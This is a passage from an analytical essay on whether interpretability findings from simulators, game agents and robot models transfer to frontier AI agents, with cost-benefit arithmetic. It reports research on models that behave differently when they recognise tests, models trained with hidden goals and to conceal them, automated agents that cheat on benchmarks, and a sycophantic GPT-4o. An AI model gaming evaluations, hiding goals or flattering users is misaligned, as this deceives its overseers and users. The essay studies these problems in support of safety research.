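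Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, and medical researchers find this out through clinical trials before doctors adopt the treatments. Interpretability research has no standard equivalent for testing whether findings on small models hold in frontier agents. Developers also replace frontier models within months, while human biology stays much the same. A result that took two years to move from a game agent to a language model might arrive after developers had adopted a different design.

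### Robots: the physical model is the deployed system

Robot control is different because researchers can study the same network that runs on real robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether concepts from the language training still affect the robot's movements. They looked at the feed-forward layers, which occur throughout a transformer. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

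$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, each $w_i$ is a fixed vector and $f_i(x)$ is its strength for this input. The researchers interpreted each vector by finding the words it makes most likely. They chose a group of vectors with a common theme, such as "slow", and set their strengths to a constant $\alpha$. Suppose a layer's output is $0.5w_1 + 3w_2$, where $w_1$ promotes "slow" and $w_2$ promotes "cup". Steering towards "slow" with $\alpha = 10$ changes the output to $10w_1 + 3w_2$. Unlike an SAE, this method needs no extra training data, which is useful because recordings of robots are expensive.

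In a sample of vectors from one model, the share with a recognisable theme was about the same before and after robot training, although the trained model outputs only movements. To test whether these themes affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten simulated tasks such as putting objects in containers. The robot's hand moved on average 28% further with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The differences were all statistically significant, but the standardised effects ranged from slightly below zero to very large, so steering was more reliable in some settings than in others.

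They also tested a 3-billion-parameter model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm lifting a toy penguin to various heights and 120 of it moving a toy seal at various speeds. The written instructions didn't mention height or speed. They then compared steering against no intervention, adding a word such as "low" to the instruction, and strengthening random vectors. Each condition had ten runs.

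Steering towards "low" produced the lowest movements, and steering towards "slow" produced the slowest. Both had a stronger effect than changing the instruction, and steering with random vectors made little difference. Steering towards "high" or "fast" gave results similar to no steering, possibly because the robot's usual movements were already high and fast.

The comparison with random vectors is good evidence that the meaning of the vectors mattered. But for the speed result, the researchers calculated what the steered model would do at each step while the robot carried out only the unsteered model's movements. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a steered robot would deal with the consequences of its own slower actions. The study measured height and displacement, so it also doesn't show whether steering makes a robot safer. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" vectors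 might combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Engineers can already limit a robot arm's speed with ordinary software, so steering would be more valuable for concepts that are hard to program, such as being careful near a child. Researchers could test such steering in simulation, where they know the position of every person and object, and then on the physical robot. Interpreting physical models for this purpose could be useful even if the findings don't transfer to language agents. But it would mainly help prevent collisions and malfunctions, and would do little to help researchers tell whether a frontier agent is deceiving its users.

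### How to test whether a finding transfers

Most claims of transfer come after researchers have seen both sets of results, which makes it easy to emphasise the similarities. A stronger test would make a prediction from small models and then check it on larger ones without adjusting the method. The rhyme results show how such a prediction could fail. Someone who had studied only the smaller Gemma-3 models would have correctly predicted a stronger probe signal at the line break in the 27-billion-parameter version, but wrongly expected that replacing the activations there would still have almost no effect.

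The Sokoban experiments suggest a suitable prediction: if researchers edit an agent's planned route before it moves, it will take the other route. A test could work like this:

1. Write simple box-pushing puzzles as text, each with a short route and a long one. The smallest models must be able to solve them, or there may be no plan to find. A game engine checks every move.
2. Use models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to choose the probe, the layer and the strength of the edit. Include random edits of the same size, and probes trained only on the puzzle's text.
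3. Before running any larger model, publish the expected success rate of the edit for each one, and the result that would count as a failure.
4. Run the same procedure on larger models from the same family, then on other families.
5. With the largest model, change one condition at a time. Let it move boxes through a software tool, then let it keep notes, then add hints that it is taking a test.

The predictions should also beat a simple alternative. Researchers could ask a second group, who know the task but haven't seen the small-model results, to forecast the same success rates. If $E_{\text{small}}$ is the average error of the predictions based on small models and $E_{\text{other}}$ is the second group's average error, then

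$$\text{benefit} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{small}}}{E_{\text{other}}}$$

A benefit of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means that the small models did not help, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. In an invented example, predictions based on the small models are success rates of 40%, 45% and 50% for three larger models, while the second group guesses 20% each time. If the true rates are 35%, 50% and 20%, the average error is about 13 percentage points with the small models and 15 for the second group, so the benefit is only 0.11. Using the small models gave much better predictions for the first two models but a much worse one for the largest, which is the most like a frontier agent.

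The fifth step would help explain such a failure. For example, the edit might work until the agent can keep notes, then fail because the agent reads its original route in them and returns to it. A monitor for that agent would need to check the notes as well as the activations.

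## How this research compares with other uses of the same effort

Finally, a funder or a researcher choosing a project has to compare what one more simulator study would add with what the same people and computers would otherwise do. Past successes matter only as evidence of how much the next study would add. Researchers learned a good deal about SAEs from the chess and Othello tests, but they would learn much less from the same test on a third board game.

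The expected net value of a study is

$$V = p_v\, p_t\, p_d\, B - C$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that its finding is valid, $p_t$ is the probability that a valid finding transfers to frontier agents, $p_d$ is the probability that a transferred finding changes a safety decision, $B$ is the value of that change and $C$ is the cost of the study. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula shows how a low cost can make up for a low chance of transfer.

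### How likely must transfer be?

The numbers in this example are invented. A study of a frontier model takes 100 units of effort, a simulator study takes 10, and a better safety decision is worth 5,000.

| | Frontier study | Simulator study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding is valid | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that it transfers | 0.8 | Unknown |
| Chance that it changes a decision | 0.1 | 0.1 |
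| Cost | 100 | 10 |

The finding about the simulator is more likely to be valid because researchers can check it against known answers. The finding about the frontier model might still fail to transfer, because developers may have replaced that model by the time anyone uses the result.

The frontier study has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 200, or 100 after subtracting its cost. The same money would fund ten simulator studies, each with a net value of $400p_t - 10$, where $p_t$ is the chance of transfer. Together, the ten studies match the frontier study's net value if $p_t$ is 0.05.

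The answer is much less favourable under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Simulator findings are half as likely to change a decision | 10% |
| Each valid finding needs a 40-unit check on a frontier model | 21% |
| A simulator study costs 50 units | 25% |
| A simulator study costs 50 units, and its findings are half as likely to change a decision | 50% |

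A cost of 50 may be more realistic than 10. Small networks save computing time, but six months of a researcher's salary is the same whether they study a Sokoban agent's weights or a language model. A lesson about evaluation might have a 25% chance of transferring, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect as high a chance for a mechanism.

Simulators can also save money by ruling out bad methods. Suppose that two out of ten candidate methods would work on a frontier model, and that testing each method there would cost 100 units, or 1,000 for all ten. If simulator tests costing 100 units in total first eliminate four of the eight bad methods, the overall cost falls to 700. If they also eliminate one of the good methods, the cost falls to 600, but half the benefit is lost.

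### Google DeepMind's priorities

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own work on sparse autoencoders, and existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act over many steps. The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.

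Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

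In this example, researchers used interpretability to correct a safety test on a frontier model, which no simulator study has done. But nobody knows the model's true rate of misbehaviour, so the 8% figure can't be checked. The researchers acknowledge that the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of what they observed, although they doubt it did.

The team recommends starting from settings that resemble future systems in important ways, such as models that reason at length or deployed models that have deceived someone. It leaves out toy models, tiny language models and constructed model organisms (models trained to have a particular unsafe trait), which it considers so artificial that a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It still sees room for good projects on them, but holds those projects to a higher standard,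 requiring a convincing safety goal and a convincing proxy task.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that a project should suit the particular skills of interpretability researchers. His team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

Few simulator studies would meet this standard. Steering vortices in Walrus has no obvious safety goal. An experiment that tests whether a reporter gives correct answers where people's labels would be wrong comes closer, since it measures something alignment researchers want from frontier agents. The team's own list of what interpretability does well includes finding things researchers might not have thought to look for, such as the board representation discovered in an Othello network.

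### Curiosity, understanding and metrics

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity and has benefits that are hard to predict. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

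Rohin Shah, whose advice had influenced the team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo agreed that it might, but thought this would require luck and that the work could also do harm. Another reader pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

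The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it. But many researchers already prefer basic science, so the team expects an additional researcher to do more good by working on practical problems.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how to allocate funding, because we remember them for succeeding and don't know how many equally curious projects led nowhere. Ngo's argument also supports only some simulator research. Studying when training leads a network to learn a law instead of a shortcut could reveal something general about learning, but scoring another SAE on a simulator of another fluid probably would not.

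Leo Gao makes a related case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares fully understanding a network to using a proper debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing, because a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing that it is about to fail.

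Gao thinks small models are useful because they may reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. But his examples are small language models, which his team trains to have unusually simple circuits. These already offer many of the advantages of a small network and are more like frontier models than a fluid simulator is. One reader thought a large model probably contains too much detail for a person ever to fully understand.

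*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises the DeepMind approach for conflating two measures of success, learning something about a model and improving a metric. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort, but must compete with simpler methods that ignore them. The essay warns that the projects that survive may be those that improve a metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. It cites Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic cautions that the descriptions may include things the activations don't contain.

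The DeepMind team partly anticipated this by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. But a correct prediction doesn't show that every part of an explanation is right. When the ground truth is known, researchers can score an explanation's accuracy separately from its usefulness. For example, they could ask a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations of a model that has read a list of chess moves, then compare the description with the resulting board position.

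### Language models with a planted goal

The main alternative source of known answers is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this. They then asked four teams who did not know the goal to investigate the model, and three identified the goal. The DeepMind team admires this study but notes that the investigators' data set contained some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the data.

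A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. In each run, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right.

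With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second language model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. SAEs helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but with the text-continuation tool it found the bias in 15.

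These results weaken the case for simulator research too. If reading activations adds little to a real audit, a better method for reading them is less likely to change a decision. But there is plenty of room for improvement on the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The planted behaviours may also be unrealistic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a goal that emerged in ordinary training might be spread more widely. They don't know which of their training methods best represents future models.

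Each testbed provides a different kind of ground truth:

| Testbed | What researchers know | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a simulator | The world's state and law | A known computation, goals and any reason to deceive |
| Game agent | The world's state and law, the reward and the agent's later moves | A known computation, and knowledge of language and people |
| Network built around a known algorithm | The network's computation | Ordinary training and complicated tasks |
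| Language model with a planted goal | The behaviour that researchers trained into it | A known computation, and assurance that natural goals look similar |

The planted-goal models are clearly the better test of whether a tool helps auditors find hidden goals. But this test shows only whether the investigator named the behaviour, so it can be hard to tell why a tool failed. In one case, a model had a habit of writing code that worked only on the test cases. SAE features pointed to something closely related, the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent still missed the habit. A test on a network with a known algorithm could show separately whether the tool's description of the computation was correct.

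Game agents could help with another weakness because they are small enough to train from the beginning with an unusual goal, such as leaving the box nearest the wall until last. Researchers could then check whether their tools find goals learned throughout training rather than added in a short period of extra training. But a Sokoban agent can't lie about its goal when an auditor asks, so this would test only part of the problem.

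### Short timelines and learned world models

The DeepMind team thinks human-level AI is likely enough within two to five years that it particularly values work that pays off in that time. Short timelines reduce the value of simulator findings because researchers must first adapt them to frontier models. Suppose a finding keeps 80% of its expected value for each year of delay, because it may arrive too late to matter. A two-year delay then leaves 64% of the value and raises the break-even chance of transfer from 5% to about 8%. If the finding keeps only half its value each year, the same delay raises the break-even chance to 20%.

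Small networks partly compensate by giving quick results. The DeepMind team argues that fast feedback matters even if advanced AI is twenty years away, and a simulator can score a method within minutes. But fast experiments help little if adapting the method takes years.

A different kind of frontier agent could matter more than the date. If future agents contain explicit learned world models, as DreamerV3 does, then methods for checking those models might carry over fairly directly. Let $q$ be the probability that the agents that matter will be of this kind. Then

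$$p_t = q\,p_{\text{world}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{world}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the chances of transfer to agents with and without such world models. If these are 30% and 2%, again invented numbers, simulator research reaches the original 5% threshold when $q$ is about 11%. It would need a $q$ of about 82% to reach the 25% threshold that applies when a simulator study costs half as much as a frontier study.

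The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. It also considers studying the current frontier a fairly robust strategy, because researchers can change direction as the frontier changes. Someone who expects a shift to robots or to planning with learned simulators should put more effort into physical models now. Even then, the most relevant models to study would be agents that act on their predictions, since a model that only forecasts a fluid's motion doesn't choose actions.

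### Access, by-products and capability gains

Whether a study is worthwhile also depends on what its researchers would otherwise have done. A frontier developer's employee who switches to studying Sokoban agents gives up rare access to the newest models. A university physicist with one graphics processor gives up much less, and already knows which conservation laws a prediction should obey. Interpreting a learned physics simulator could therefore be a good use of the physicist's time even if it would be a poor use of the employee's.

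Open access is a weaker argument for simulators than it used to be. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, including a set with 14 billion parameters, along with the investigator agent. Researchers outside the large companies can therefore study hidden goals in language models too, although these models take more computing power to run than a Sokoban agent.

Some simulator research would be worthwhile even if it didn't help alignment. It might improve weather forecasts, make robots more reliable or reveal a useful way to describe a flow. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, mentions benefits for linguistics and cognitive science and urges the field to diversify away from AI safety. These benefits are a good reason for science funders to pay for the research. An alignment funder should count them only if they help with alignment or if another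 funder shares the cost.

By-products can also be harmful. Potts lists cases where interpretability led to better AI systems, including an image classifier in 2013 and newer alternatives to the transformer. He presents them as successes, but a safety funder may worry about making AI more capable before it is safe. We would account for this risk by subtracting the expected harm from $V$. The risk is especially relevant to research on world models, because work that begins by diagnosing a model's errors often ends with a way to train a more accurate one. The harm is smaller if companies would soon have found the same improvement anyway.

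Potts also finds that interpretability has contributed little to safety so far. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. There is no public sign that interpretability helped. If he were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. This research should therefore be compared with better behavioural tests as well as with other kinds of interpretability research.

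### Problems that can be scored automatically

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which may change the comparison in favour of simulators. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave groups of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failing of a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. Their best methods reduced all ten failings the researchers studied, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

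The best method from the automated agents beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven failings for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks can measure success on them, and contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Carlsmith likewise suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the difficulty of evaluating alignment research could be a barrier to automating it. Simulators can make part of the latent-knowledge problem easier to evaluate. For example, a program can check a reporter's answers against the true pressure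 in a simulated tank without human judgement, so automated researchers could try hundreds of ways to train the reporter.

Automation could also lower the break-even chance of transfer. In the example where a simulator study costs 50 units and a frontier study costs 100, suppose that researchers' time accounts for 45 units of each. If agents do the same work for 4/150 of the price, the studies cost about 6 and 56 units, and the break-even chance drops from 25% to about 6%. This assumes that agents can do all of the researchers' work, which nobody has shown for interpreting simulators.

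Agents may find methods that only suit the scoring. Chen and colleagues found that results from optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise, and they caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, automated researchers worked on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the performance gap in five days for about $18,000. But The Decoder reports that on new tasks, the best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and only 47% in code.

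An automated search on one simulated tank could find a reporter that exploits some peculiarity of that tank. Researchers would need to run the search on several different simulators and test the results on others that the agents never see. They would also need to test the winning methods on language models, where planted-goal benchmarks can already score them automatically.

Anthropic concludes that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. If so, a new simulator test that is hard to pass by accident is a better investment than another manual analysis of a Sokoban agent. But such a test would mostly score answers about the world's state, not explanations of how a trained network computes.
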